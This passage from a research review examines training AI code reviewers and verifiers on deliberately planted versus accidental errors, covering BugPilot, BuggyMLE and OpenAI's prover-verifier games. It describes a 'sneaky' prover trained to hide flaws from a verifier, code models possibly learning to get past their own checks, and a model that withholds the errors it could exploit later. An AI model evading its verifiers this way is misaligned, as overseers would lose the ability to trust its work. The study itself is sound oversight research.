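In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained one small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, without such a tie, both to plant bugs and to repair them. The planter earned a reward when the repairer fixed a bug on some attempts but not all. The planted bugs got harder and the repairer got better at fixing them, but its success on bugs from other sources rose at first and then fell, most clearly on bugs that people had written or edited. The planter had drifted towards difficult but unrealistic bugs, which the tests could not distinguish from realistic ones.

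To counter the drift, Choi and colleagues rewarded the planter for bugs that resembled a set of 900 reference bugs, and they mixed the reference bugs into the repairer's training. The average repair rate was 7 percentage points higher than with ordinary self-play. On natural errors from two language models, the rate doubled, rising by 11 points. It rose by 3.4 points on the bugs involving people, many of which annotators had planted in correct programs.

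The experiment measures how well the model repairs bugs, which is easier in one respect than detecting them because the model knows that a bug exists and sees the output of the failing tests. The remedy also needs examples of the target errors. For a highly capable overseen model, developers would have only the errors that somebody had found, and a planter rewarded for planting similar ones could miss the same kinds of errors that people had missed.

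### Code reviewers since CriticGPT

In September 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a coding model trained specifically to review code, according to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025). The model can read a whole code base and run its tests, whereas CriticGPT saw one short answer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that CriticGPT shaped their methods but was unsuitable for deployment. They do not say whether OpenAI used planted bugs to train the new reviewer.

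They say that they accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for precision, because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. But for the automated checks that OpenAI uses while training code-writing models, they recommend catching as many mistakes as possible and tolerating false alarms. If caution caused CriticGPT's omissions, that caution would therefore do more harm in a verifier for training than in a tool for programmers.

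The newer reviewer found a larger share of known problems in human-written code than in code from Codex. Developers also changed their code after 53% of its comments on human work and 46% on Codex's. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, but they watch this comparison for signs that the code-writing model is learning to get past its own checks. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz points out that the writer and the reviewer are the same model. Trębacz also says that reviews of natural code are hard to judge, and recalls needing an hour to discover that a comment that had seemed wrong was right.

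Training on natural bugs does not guarantee transfer either. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug detector trained on real bugs, which its developers traced back from later repairs. Before training, its F1 score was 0.09 below that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on held-out bugs from the same pipeline, and training closed the gap. On bugs from the code base of Cognition, one of the two companies that developed the detector, the gap shrank only from 0.49 to 0.29. Some of CriticGPT's weakness on natural bugs may likewise reflect the usual drop in performance on new material.

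Other developers have trained critics without planting bugs. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a critic when its comments helped a fixed code-writing model correct its attempts. The critic also helped stronger code-writing models, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a verifier on a more capable model's mistakes.

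General-purpose models have meanwhile become good reviewers. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested review agents on 1,000 changes to public projects, each containing a bug that people had later confirmed. The best agent with Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, named the bug in its top five comments in 47.7% of cases. With Claude Opus 5, from July, the figure was 71.9%. The agent with Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change went in, and 64.2% of those that people discovered only afterwards.

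Results were up to 25.5% worse on a company's private code, partly because more of its bugs required knowledge of the wider project. Feng and colleagues give an example in which a new setting silently changes a program's output from timestamps to fractions. Each changed file is internally consistent, and a reviewer can find the mistake only by comparing the assumptions in three of them. OpenAI had restricted its work on CriticGPT to errors that a critic can point out in one place.

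## Deliberate and accidental bugs in BugPilot

In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) collected bugs that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 planted deliberately and bugs it introduced by accident while writing ordinary code. Comparing the two comes close to separating the errors a model can plant from those it makes unintentionally. If whole families of error appeared only among the accidental bugs, the model would be planting a narrower range of errors than it makes, as the imagination ceiling implies. The experiments measure how well models repair the bugs, not whether they can detect them.

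### Two ways to get bugs from one model

Claude worked in 128 Python projects as an agent that could open files, edit them and run commands. In the BugInstruct condition, it was told to introduce a subtle bug that would make an existing test fail. In the FeatAdd condition, it was told to think of a new feature and add it without breaking anything. The feature had to involve related changes in at least two files.

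The researchers then ran each project's tests. If a test failed, they kept the altered project as a bug, and a model wrote a bug report from the test output. If every test passed, they had Claude keep changing the code until one failed, so some of the accidental bugs may have taken several attempts.

*BugPilot* adds three older collections to compare kinds of bug. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from public projects. R2E-Gym creates bugs by undoing changes that people made to such projects, and SWE-Smith contains bugs made by fixed rules and by language models. A model that White (2025) identifies as OpenAI's o3, in a blog post also called *BugPilot*, summarised the bugs and grouped them into ten categories.

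Most of the bugs planted on instruction fell into two of these categories. Some were failures to track state, such as a cache that the program never refreshes. Others were copying errors, in which two parts of a program share an object when each should have its own, like the `[ [] ] * n` bug that a contractor planted for CriticGPT. The accidental bugs were spread much more evenly across the categories, in roughly the same proportions as in the two human collections.

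The prompt can explain what looks like a limit on Claude's imagination. In the BugInstruct prompt, the researchers suggested five kinds of bug, all involving shared state or objects that change unexpectedly. They also asked for bugs that nobody could reliably find by reading the code, which rules out most missing imports and wrong operators. Claude planted roughly what the prompt described, so the clustering reflects the researchers' suggestions more than the limits of what Claude could have planted. A fairer test would be to ask for a bug without giving examples, or to name all ten categories and see which Claude could fill.

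The accidental bugs may also be less evenly spread than they appear. The paper gives one example for most of the categories. Its example of a copying error comes from Pygments, a program that colours source code, where a test failed with a message congratulating the developer on improving a colour contrast and asking for an update to the stored values. Nothing in this example involves copying. If o3 misclassified many bugs like this, its mistakes would have scattered bugs across the categories and made the distribution look more even.

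Improving a contrast is not an error, which is a bigger problem for anyone training a verifier. In another example, Claude added a set of technology terms to Faker, a library that generates made-up data. A test failed because it expected the old list of sets, and a programmer would probably have updated the test. Other examples look like real mistakes, such as a change to a type checker that kept objects in memory after they were no longer needed. But a failing test doesn't show which kind of change caused it, and a verifier rewarded for flagging the new Faker terms would learn to reject sound work, much as BugLab's verifier learned to "repair" correct code.

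Mahmud had similar trouble with hardware designs. Most models seemed to miss 30–50% of the bugs from one code generator, until an audit showed that the simulations used as the answer key had distorted the result.

### Difficulty and training value

The accidental bugs were harder for Claude to repair, and they were the most useful addition to the training of a smaller model:

| Source of bugs | Fixed by Claude Sonnet 4 | Fixed by GPT-5 | Fixed by GPT-4o | Average length of change, in tokens | 32B model's score after extra training |
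| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R2E-Gym | 63.5% | 68.7% | 32.8% | 353 | 50.73% |
| SWE-Smith | 65.9% | 77.5% | 29.4% | 598 | 50.53% |
| BugInstruct (planted) | 54.6% | 67.8% | 13.4% | 435 | 49.87% |
| FeatAdd (accidental) | 41.4% | 53.4% | 18.5% | 4,376 | 51.93% |

Claude repaired only 41.4% of the bugs it had caused by accident, even when given a bug report. It could evidently understand the bugs it repaired, although it had not detected them when it introduced them. GPT-5 also repaired a smaller share of the accidental bugs than of the planted ones, but the weaker GPT-4o repaired a larger share, so the accidental bugs are not inherently harder.

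The obvious alternative explanation is length, since the accidental changes were ten times as long as the planted ones. They were longer because adding a feature takes a lot of code. About half of the added lines were documentation, but the ratio was even larger for code alone, at 207 lines to 15. The planted bugs were more realistic in length, since the average change in SWE-bench Verified is 394 tokens long.

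Errors are harder to fix when they involve large changes, whether they were planted or accidental. *BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight public coding benchmarks and found that the size and spread of the required change accounted for about 76% of the variation in models' average success. This is a large effect, though eight benchmarks is a small sample. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* found that large changes also make errors harder to detect, with reviewers' F1 score 15 times lower on them. To rule out change size as the reason deliberate and accidental bugs differ in difficulty, BugPilot would need a third condition in which Claude adds a working feature of the usual size and plants a bug inside it.

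To measure how useful the bugs were for training, Sonwane and colleagues had Claude repair them and trained a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, to imitate the successful repairs. After training on 5,621 repairs of bugs from R2E-Gym and SWE-Smith, the model solved 49.87% of SWE-bench Verified. Training on about 1,200 more repairs left that score unchanged when the bugs were planted, but raised it to 51.93% when they were accidental.

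That gain is about ten problems out of 500. Each score averages three test runs, which reduces the effect of luck in testing but not in training, and apparently only one model was trained per score. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. A later abstract of *BugPilot* gives a gain of over 4%, but that is relative to models trained on R2E-Gym and SWE-Smith, not BugInstruct.

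After training on accidental bugs, the model solved 64.4% of the problems at least once in three attempts, compared with 65.0% after training on planted bugs. It solved 39.4% in all three attempts, compared with 33.0%. So the accidental bugs made the model more consistent without widening the range of problems it could solve. That range would probably have grown if they had taught the model about kinds of error missing from the planted bugs.

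The gain didn't appear in a smaller model either. Sonwane and colleagues describe the 14B version of Qwen3 as following the same trend, but its score fell from 41.13% to 40.40% after the same kind of imitation training on accidental bugs. Reinforcement learning on the accidental bugs raised the scores to 42.20% for the 14B model and 52.40% for the 32B model. There was no matching run on the planted bugs, so these figures can't show that accidental bugs are better for training.

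Training by imitation also limited the smaller model to bugs that Claude had managed to repair, which left out the accidental bugs that were hardest for Claude. Those bugs matter most if the worry is about errors a perturber doesn't understand.

Mahmud's hardware study did measure detection, and ten of its twelve models missed more of the real bugs than of the planted ones. Mahmud suggests that a planted change alters a single visible token, while an accidental bug sits in code that a model wrote to look right. But such mechanical changes poorly represent the bugs a capable perturber would plant.

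*SWE-at-Scale* also supports the idea that intention affects realism. It compares two older methods. One tells a model to edit correct code so that it fails, and the other asks the model to rewrite existing code from scratch, so that any bug is unintended. The paper attributes the difference in their results to rewriting being closer to how programmers introduce bugs. Yet bugs planted by a model that had learned from real repairs in reverse were more realistic than those from either method. It seems a planted bug can be realistic if the model planting it has good examples to learn from.

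### Planted bugs that pass for honest mistakes

BugInstruct's planted bugs came from a 2025 model with a narrow prompt. BuggyMLE used newer models to plant bugs in machine-learning projects and gave them no list of bug types. The planting agent explored a project and could change anything in the data handling, the model or the evaluation, as long as the change caused a crash or a clearly worse score. Wu and colleagues controlled the difficulty by setting how many files and lines the agent had to change.

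Another agent then applied each change separately to the original project. In the first batch, 97 of 364 changes made no material difference to the score on the final test data, and the researchers removed nearly all of these from the smaller test sets. Measuring only the combined damage would not have revealed them, because a few effective bugs can hide many harmless edits.

Claude Opus 5 rated each change from 1 to 5 for how plausibly a competent engineer could have made it by mistake. The average was 3.40. A rating of 1 meant overt sabotage, such as code that relies on an invented fact about the data, with a comment to justify it. One bug with a high rating was in code that trains a network to classify dog breeds. The network has to be switched into training mode, and checking its progress switches it out again. The altered code switched training mode on only once, at the start, instead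 of in every round, so part of the network stopped updating for 44 of the 45 rounds.

A machine-learning practitioner who had not seen the ratings judged 27 of 30 randomly chosen bugs to be plausible in real projects. The bugs that looked like honest mistakes, rated 4 or 5, were the hardest to repair. Claude Sonnet 5 completely removed 16% of them, compared with 27–28% of the rest. Many of these harder bugs were poor modeling choices that break no rule of the language and do harm only with particular datasets.

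These results weaken the case that deliberately planting bugs makes them unrealistic. *WitnessGym* (2026), which plants bugs in real projects, also found in blinded comparisons that the planted changes were hard to tell from bugs in the projects' own histories.

Even if every bug in BuggyMLE looked like an honest mistake, whole categories of honest mistakes could be missing, and rating the bugs one at a time would not reveal the gap. Many of the planted changes also came with a comment explaining why the new code was supposedly better. A verifier could learn to distrust such comments instead of learning to read the code.

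Planted bugs can still be useful for training. Wu and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3.5-9B on repairs of BuggyMLE's bugs, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning on increasingly large sets of bugs. Its success on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 natural problems from ordinary software projects, rose from 24.3% to 33.0%. Better use of tools can't be the whole reason, because after the imitation stage the share of its tool commands that worked had risen from 75.5% to 95.1%, but its success on the natural problems had fallen to 18.3%. A version trained only on small sets of bugs also did worse than the original model, at 17.0%. Difficulty may therefore matter as much as whether a bug is deliberate, and BugPilot did not vary the two separately.

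*SWE-Hub* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Baidu that imitates the circumstances in which programmers cause bugs. Its planting agent first picks a reason a programmer might have for changing the code, such as making it faster or simpler. It then rewrites a block of code so that the change looks sensible but breaks something another part of the program relies on. For example, a faster function may return its results in a different order, causing a distant module that depended on the old order to fail. The agent can also change several modules together, so that individually reasonable edits conflict with each other.

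CriticGPT's training did not cover such bugs. A perturber that starts from a reason to change the code may also introduce bugs it would not have listed if simply asked for bugs. Zeng and colleagues describe how the system works but give no results from training on its bugs, so its effect on verifiers is unknown.

### When the accidents run out

Sonwane and colleagues point out that their method may become less effective over time, because a model that adds features without breaking anything produces no more bugs. They suggest letting the smaller model in training cause the bugs itself, which is similar to Self-play SWE-RL, where one model both makes bugs and learns to repair them. This would maintain the supply of bugs, but they would come from a weaker model.

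Accidental bugs also show only how existing models fail. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) concludes that as models get stronger, low-level bugs become rarer, while errors of logic and meaning become more prominent and may arise in more complex situations. A verifier trained on accidental bugs from one generation of models will therefore face a different mix of bugs from the next. Developers could collect accidental bugs from the overseen model itself as soon as it exists. That would remove the gap between perturber and overseen model, but only for bugs that someone or something notices.

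In FeatAdd, bugs are detected by the project's existing tests. These cover what the software did before, so they can catch damage to old behaviour but usually not a mistake inside the new feature. Zeng and colleagues call the same limit for planted bugs the verification coverage paradox, meaning that the most severe and subtle bugs may be the ones existing tests are least able to confirm. They propose having a model write a new test that fails on the altered code and passes on the original. Someone would have to suspect an accidental bug before writing a test for it.

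Accidental bugs also lack the precise label that comes with a planted bug. The recorded edit is an entire feature, several thousand tokens long on average, and the failing test shows only that something in it is incompatible with the old code. Applying each change separately, as BuggyMLE does, could sometimes narrow the search, but the parts of a feature often depend on one another and may not run alone.

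## Arithmetic and sudoku errors copied from the model's own

Each step in arithmetic has one right answer, unlike in software, so researchers can match planted errors with natural ones exactly. David Wu, Kapur, Sahai and Russell at the University of California, Berkeley, did this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using a script that imitates the mistakes of small language models. The script could reproduce nearly all of the models' multiplication errors, but models trained on its errors still missed many natural ones.

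The idea came from self-driving cars. A driving model trained only on correct driving drifted to the edge of its lane, because it had never learned to recover from a bad position. Its developers fixed this by shifting the camera view at random during training and teaching the model to steer back. The Berkeley researchers hoped that planted errors would likewise teach language models to recover from their own mistakes, without the expense of reinforcement learning.

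### A script that imitates the models' mistakes

The experiments used Qwen2.5-Math, gemma-3 and Llama-3.2 models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4×4 sudoku puzzles. The researchers first trained models on correct step-by-step solutions and studied the mistakes these models still made. They then wrote a script that plants similar mistakes. Half of the errors it plants in the addition steps of multiplication problems are carrying errors. The rest change one or two digits or shift the answer by up to 100.

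One example in the paper is 1234 × 5678. Multiplying 1234 by 8 gives 9,872 and by 70 gives 86,380, so the first addition is 9,872 + 86,380. With carries included, the first four columns from the right add up to 2, 15, 12 and 16. The last four digits are therefore 6252, and the 1 carried into the ten-thousands column turns the 8 into a 9, so the correct sum is 96,252.

To plant a carrying error, the script picks a column that adds up to 9 or 10 and swaps one total for the other. Here it treats the 9 as a 10, so it writes 0 and carries 1, and the sum becomes 106,252. If uncorrected, this error would make the final product 10,000 too high.

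In the training example, the wrong sum comes first, then the words "Ah! I made a mistake", then the correct sum. The researchers trained the model to produce the admission and the correction, but not the wrong sum. One in five training solutions contained one to four planted errors, and the rest were correct.

The sudoku puzzles were easy ones that always had a cell with only one possible number. Half of the planted errors were invalid moves. The other half filled a cell before the solver could know which number belonged there.

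The researchers also tried asking language models to plant errors. The models often made implausible errors or wrote that they were making a mistake, much like the models that marked their planted bugs with a comment.

### Almost complete coverage

To measure coverage, the researchers collected 100 faulty multiplication solutions from each model trained only on correct work. They cut each solution off just before its first wrong step and used the script to generate 10,000 wrong versions of that step. These included the exact wrong step for 95.3% of Qwen2.5's errors, 99.0% of gemma-3's and 96.0% of Llama-3.2's.

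The high coverage mostly shows that the models' errors were small. For a six-digit answer, the script can produce fewer than 700 different wrong numbers, so 10,000 attempts will produce nearly all of them.

A second measurement is better evidence that the planted errors were realistic. For about 70% of Qwen2.5's errors and 30% of gemma-3's, the script had more than a 15% chance of producing exactly the same wrong step in a single attempt. The researchers did not measure this coverage for sudoku.

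### Natural errors that the models missed

To test error recognition, the researchers gave each trained model an unfinished solution that ended with an error. They checked whether the model's next line flagged a mistake and whether the line after that was correct. Some errors came from the script. The rest were natural errors, made by a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

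| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Qwen2.5 did best on natural multiplication errors, but it often failed to fix the errors it had recognised. It corrected 99% of the planted errors but only 40% of the natural ones. In a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the wrong result.

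Training on planted errors also improved the models' final answers only a little. In multiplication, accuracy rose by less than 5 percentage points. In sudoku, it rose by roughly 10 points for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 and not at all for gemma-3.

In the formula, the total miss rate here comes almost entirely from *m*₁, the miss rate on covered errors. Gemma-3 missed 80% of the natural multiplication errors, but only 1% of its errors were outside the script's range, so a script with perfect coverage could have lowered the total miss rate by about one percentage point. Qwen2.5 missed 22%. Even if it missed every uncovered error, those would account for fewer than 5 of the 22 points, so it must have missed at least about 18% of the covered ones. These are rough sums, since the researchers measured coverage and recognition on different samples, but a script that planted a wider range of errors would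 still have made almost no difference here.

Unlike in BugLab's test on real bugs, nobody had removed the easy errors beforehand, and recognition fell anyway.

The test does not measure false alarms. Every unfinished solution ended with an error, and the researchers did not count needless corrections elsewhere. The 78% is therefore weak evidence of how useful Qwen2.5 would be as a verifier, because a verifier must also accept correct work.

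### Why a covered error can still be hard to find

The Berkeley researchers attribute the drop to context. The script chooses steps at random, so it plants many errors in steps the model would normally get right. Natural errors occur where the model's calculation fails. If the model checks a sum by redoing it, it will detect a planted error because its answer is different, but it may repeat a natural error and accept the sum as correct. Cases in which Qwen2.5 flagged its mistake and then repeated it are consistent with this explanation, though the researchers did not establish how the models check a step.

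The researchers suspected that multiplication was a poor choice of task because checking a step is about as hard as doing it. They therefore added sudoku, where checking a move only requires looking at the other numbers in its row, column and box. But Qwen2.5's recognition rate fell much further in sudoku than in multiplication. Either the models did not learn the easy check, or they learned to use it only on moves that resembled the planted errors.

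An earlier study, *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024), found a similar drop inside models trained on artificial word problems in which some quantities have to be calculated before others. The models' most common mistake was to start on a quantity too early. A small classifier that read a model's internal state predicted with 99% accuracy whether a given quantity was ready to calculate. But when the model had started on a quantity too early, the classifier detected this only about 60% of the time.

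The two figures are compatible because a model's mistakes are not a random sample of possible mistakes. The model starts on a quantity too early when it wrongly treats the quantity as ready, which happens when its internal state is least reliable. A perturber that picks quantities at random will mostly produce easier cases of the same type of error.

This suggests that a perturber has to produce a suitable wrong answer and also put it where it is likely to fool the verifier. Co-training rewards the perturber for finding such places, but a fixed script can't search for them.

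### Checking someone else's work

In the Berkeley test, each model continued a solution as if it had written the errors itself. A verifier normally reads another model's work, which may be easier. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same errors either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Across 14 models without special training in long reasoning, success was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own answer.

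This can't explain the gap between planted and natural errors, because in the Berkeley test both kinds were in the model's own solution, but it suggests that a separate verifier might find more of both. Tsui also collected natural errors that models had failed to correct and showed them to the same models as if a user had made them. The models caught only 4.3–10.8%, so most of these errors evidently remained hard to catch even when they were presented as someone else's.

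A verifier whose weaknesses differ from those of the model it oversees might do better. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, trained separate verifiers on planted errors in logical arguments. Their program changes one step, for example by applying a rule backwards, and recalculates everything after it. It then checks that the changed step does not follow from the steps before it.

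Chi and Wang tested a verifier based on Llama-3.1-8B on ProcessBench, a collection of model-written solutions to mathematics problems in which people have marked the first error. The verifier's F1 score, which here combines success on faulty and correct solutions, rose from 4.1 to 10.0 after training on 5,000 examples and to 19.2 after 20,000. Training on planted errors in logic therefore helped it modestly in finding natural errors in mathematics, though 19.2 out of 100 is still poor. The starting score was so low that some of the gain may have come from learning to answer in the required form. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates may not cover all the errors models make in open-ended reasoning.

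The same training helped more directly when the task was to choose the best of eight answers to a logic problem. The average score rose from 0.528 to 0.591 with answers from Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.567 to 0.615 with answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The wrong answers in this test were natural errors, so training on planted errors can help a verifier judge natural ones.

The gap between planted and natural errors persists in other checking tasks. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tests AI systems that review scientific papers. All of them did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions planted by a language model, although real mistakes may also differ in kind.

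### More training on errors and corrections

The Berkeley experiments used small models and fairly brief training by imitation. Ye and colleagues had more success when they included planted errors and corrections from the start. On one set of hard word problems, accuracy rose from 78% to 94% when planted errors came before up to half of the steps in the training solutions. Adding such examples later helped little if the researchers adjusted only a small part of the model. Retraining the whole model worked, but took as much computation as the original training.

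Their problems were unusually well suited to planted errors, because almost the only possible mistake was starting on a quantity too early. The gain was also in correct final answers, so it does not measure how many natural errors the models recognised. Still, it shows that the Berkeley result is not a general limit on learning from planted errors.

Results with less artificial examples are mixed. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. One test used real errors made by another language model. Before training, the model's success rate on this test was 89% lower when the error was in its own answer than when it was in a user's message. After training, it was 21% lower, but the model still reached the right answer in only 23% of cases when the error was in its own answer.

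*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) cites a less encouraging experiment by Kang and colleagues, who varied how many training examples showed a wrong answer being corrected. Llama-3.1-8B made such a correction 5.0% of the time when no examples contained one and 5.3% of the time when all of them did.

### Reinforcement learning with planted errors

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for giving the right answer, so the model does not need a prepared correction to copy. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put randomly chosen wrong answers into a conversation, either as the model's earlier replies or as a user's suggestion, and rewarded the model for answering correctly anyway.

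The training worked well against planted errors. On Social IQA, a test of everyday social reasoning, the researchers planted three wrong replies before each question. Gemma-2-2b scored 16 percentage points higher when trained with planted errors than when trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and Qwen3-4B scored 8 points higher. When the models made three attempts of their own, with no feedback between them, the differences shrank to 1 and 2 points. For a third model, the reported scores with and without planted errors are identical to two decimals at every attempt, which looks like a copying mistake.

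In one better result, gemma-2-2b scored 34.9% on a set of 198 graduate-level science questions after three attempts of its own, compared with 26.8% after ordinary training. Nam and colleagues nonetheless conclude that their method mainly restores the ability a model would have had without the misleading answers. It does not reliably help with problems the model could not already solve. This fits the Berkeley explanation, since a randomly chosen wrong answer is often one the model would not have given.

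Reinforcement learning does not guarantee self-correction either. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that it failed to produce self-correction in Korean when the models lacked enough reasoning ability in that language. It did help in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), where a trained AI agent corrected failed calls to software tools 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the untrained version. But the tool's response usually makes a failed call obvious, so this result reflects the ability to repair errors more than the ability to detect them.

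*DenoiseRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to reach the right answer from a faulty beginning. Beginnings written by a weaker model led to better overall performance than the model's own faulty beginnings or random errors, apparently because they remained disruptive later in training. Matching the model's own errors was therefore not all that mattered. The experiment measured reasoning and recovery, so a verifier might not benefit in the same way. But the weaker model's errors occurred naturally, and they helped a stronger model even though nobody had designed them to be difficult.

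## The stronger model as perturber in prover-verifier games

The most direct reply to the imagination ceiling is to have the best available model, perhaps the overseen model itself, plant the errors. This removes the capability gap that premise 2 relies on.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried something close to this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). Using models from the GPT-4 family, they trained a strong model to solve school mathematics problems and a much weaker one to check the solutions. They mainly wanted solutions that people could check easily, but the training also produced a verifier and a model that writes convincing wrong solutions.

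### A helpful and a sneaky prover

The strong model, called the prover, gets one of two roles at random for each problem. It earns reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but they must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. In the sneaky role, the prover is instructed to write an explanation that is as coherent as possible except for a subtle flaw that changes the answer. It writes this solution from scratch instead of altering a correct one, so there is no record of where the flaw is. The verifier therefore learns only to score whole solutions and never has to identify the faulty line.

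In each round, the verifier trains first. In the first round it trains on the prover's ordinary attempts, so all the errors are natural, and it learns to score right solutions above wrong ones. The verifier then stays fixed while the prover trains against it. Some of the prover's new solutions go into the verifier's training material for the next round, and both models start again from their original state, so only the training material changes between rounds.

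When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for solutions that fitted its role, helpful and sneaky solutions drifted into different styles, and a very small classifier could tell them apart throughout training. A verifier could do the same without checking any mathematics, much as it might exploit traces of editing. Another reward worked better. It uses *V*′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score in a batch of solutions to the same problem:

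$$R=\begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the answer fits the role}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it does not}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The prover loses a point for an unconvincing solution even if the solution fits the role, so being convincing takes priority. With this reward, the small classifier could tell the roles apart almost perfectly at the end of the first round but did little better than chance in the last round.

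### Why the verifier moves first

In the theory behind the game, the verifier first commits to a way of scoring solutions, and the prover then responds with the solutions that earn it the most reward. The verifier therefore has to be robust to the prover's best response. If the prover committed first, the verifier would only have to reject the particular wrong solutions the prover had chosen, and others might still fool it.

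Kirchner and colleagues prove that when neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the verifier accepts the helpful prover's solutions, which are all correct, and rejects every wrong one. In the second half of the proof, a verifier that has chosen its best strategy must have zero loss, because a perfect verifier would. If some wrong solution still scored above zero, the sneaky prover could get a higher reward by switching to it, which contradicts the assumption that neither side can gain by changing its strategy.

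But the proof assumes that the prover can produce any solution, and therefore that there is no limit to the errors it can come up with. A real prover produces only some of the possible wrong solutions, and the guarantee doesn't cover the rest.

### What the verifier gained

In the main run, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. To measure the verifier's progress, the researchers trained new attackers against it and counted the training steps until one succeeded. Two of the three kinds of attacker succeeded when 95% of their solutions were wrong and these wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The third kind trained only for high scores and succeeded when its accuracy fell below 20%.

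Over five rounds, numbered from 0, the attackers generally needed more and more steps to beat the verifier. Two kinds of attacker could still beat the main verifier until round 4. After round 0, none could beat a verifier ten times larger within 8,000 steps. The attackers were versions of the same model as the prover, so these tests don't show how the verifier would do against errors that this model never makes.

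The game worked badly when the verifier was as large as the prover, because the verifier did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover so similar to the verifier can easily simulate its mistakes, though they can't rule out poor training settings as the cause. If they are right, developers may have trouble using one copy of the overseen model as the perturber and another as the verifier.

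One test came closer to natural errors by using mistakes the helpful prover made while trying to solve problems correctly. The verifier had to pick the best solution from equal numbers of the prover's right and wrong ones, and it did better in later rounds. But each verifier judged solutions from the same round's prover, and those solutions had also become clearer over the rounds, so they may simply have been easier to judge.

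### What people could spot

In the main human trial, 75 people made 15,983 judgements, with 45 seconds for each solution. They judged the helpful prover's solutions from later rounds faster and more accurately than those from earlier rounds. Training for correct answers alone had the opposite effect. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on the resulting solutions as on less optimised ones.

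The evidence that sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge is much weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten people had a minute to judge each solution and grew less accurate over the rounds. The participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain the decline, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. Kirchner and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate small portions of each solution. The average portion improved over the rounds while the worst stayed bad, which suggests that the flaws took up less of the text. They propose using the sneaky prover to plant errors for training critics.

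OpenAI gives two examples of sneaky solutions to the same problem. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. The solution from round 1 is correct until it gives 5 × 9 as 36. The solution from round 3 multiplies correctly but makes Shawna five times as old as Aliya, which gives 75 for the father's age. The second error is harder to notice, but any teacher would recognise both, so the prover had become better at hiding familiar kinds of error. School problems may leave little room for unfamiliar kinds, so these examples are weak evidence about what a capable perturber could come up with in research mathematics.

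### The cost in accuracy

The game raised the helpful prover's accuracy only about half as much as training for correct answers alone did. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two accuracies at roughly 60% and 80%. The gap was wider in their own small version of the game, at 22.3% against 57.0%. They then trained one model to solve the problems and another to rewrite the solutions so the verifier could check them. This kept accuracy at 56.9%, but they did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

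A developer who only wants a verifier can mostly ignore this drawback, because the perturber doesn't have to be the model that customers use. But it matters again if the verifier works well only on solutions written in the clear style it was trained on.

### What equal ability leaves open

A copy of the overseen model can in principle produce any error that the overseen model makes, but it may not produce the same errors when asked to plant some, as the different mixes of planted and accidental bugs in BugPilot suggest. Kirchner and colleagues also ran a version without roles, in which the prover earned reward only for high scores. Nobody asked this prover for errors, but training favoured the ones that got past the verifier, as it might with an overseen model that trains against a verifier's scores. The resulting verifiers became more robust to this kind of pressure, but only sometimes to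 sneaky provers, even though both kinds of prover used the same underlying model.

Someone also has to check that a planted error is real. The prover-verifier game does this by comparing the final answer with a known one, so a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning counts as correct. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a similar check. Gemini 2.5 Pro inserts a wrong answer in the middle of a chain of reasoning and carries it through to the conclusion. The researchers keep the result only if the final answer differs from the known one, the length has changed by at most 15%, and no phrase such as "I made a mistake" gives the error away.

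Kim and Lee gave their sneaky model the right answer so that it could produce a different one. This isn't possible for problems that nobody has solved. The perturber could start from work that experts trust, but someone would still have to confirm that its change made the work worse, which is harder when the error is subtle.

A model with aims of its own might also hold back the errors that it could best exploit later.

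### Shared blind spots

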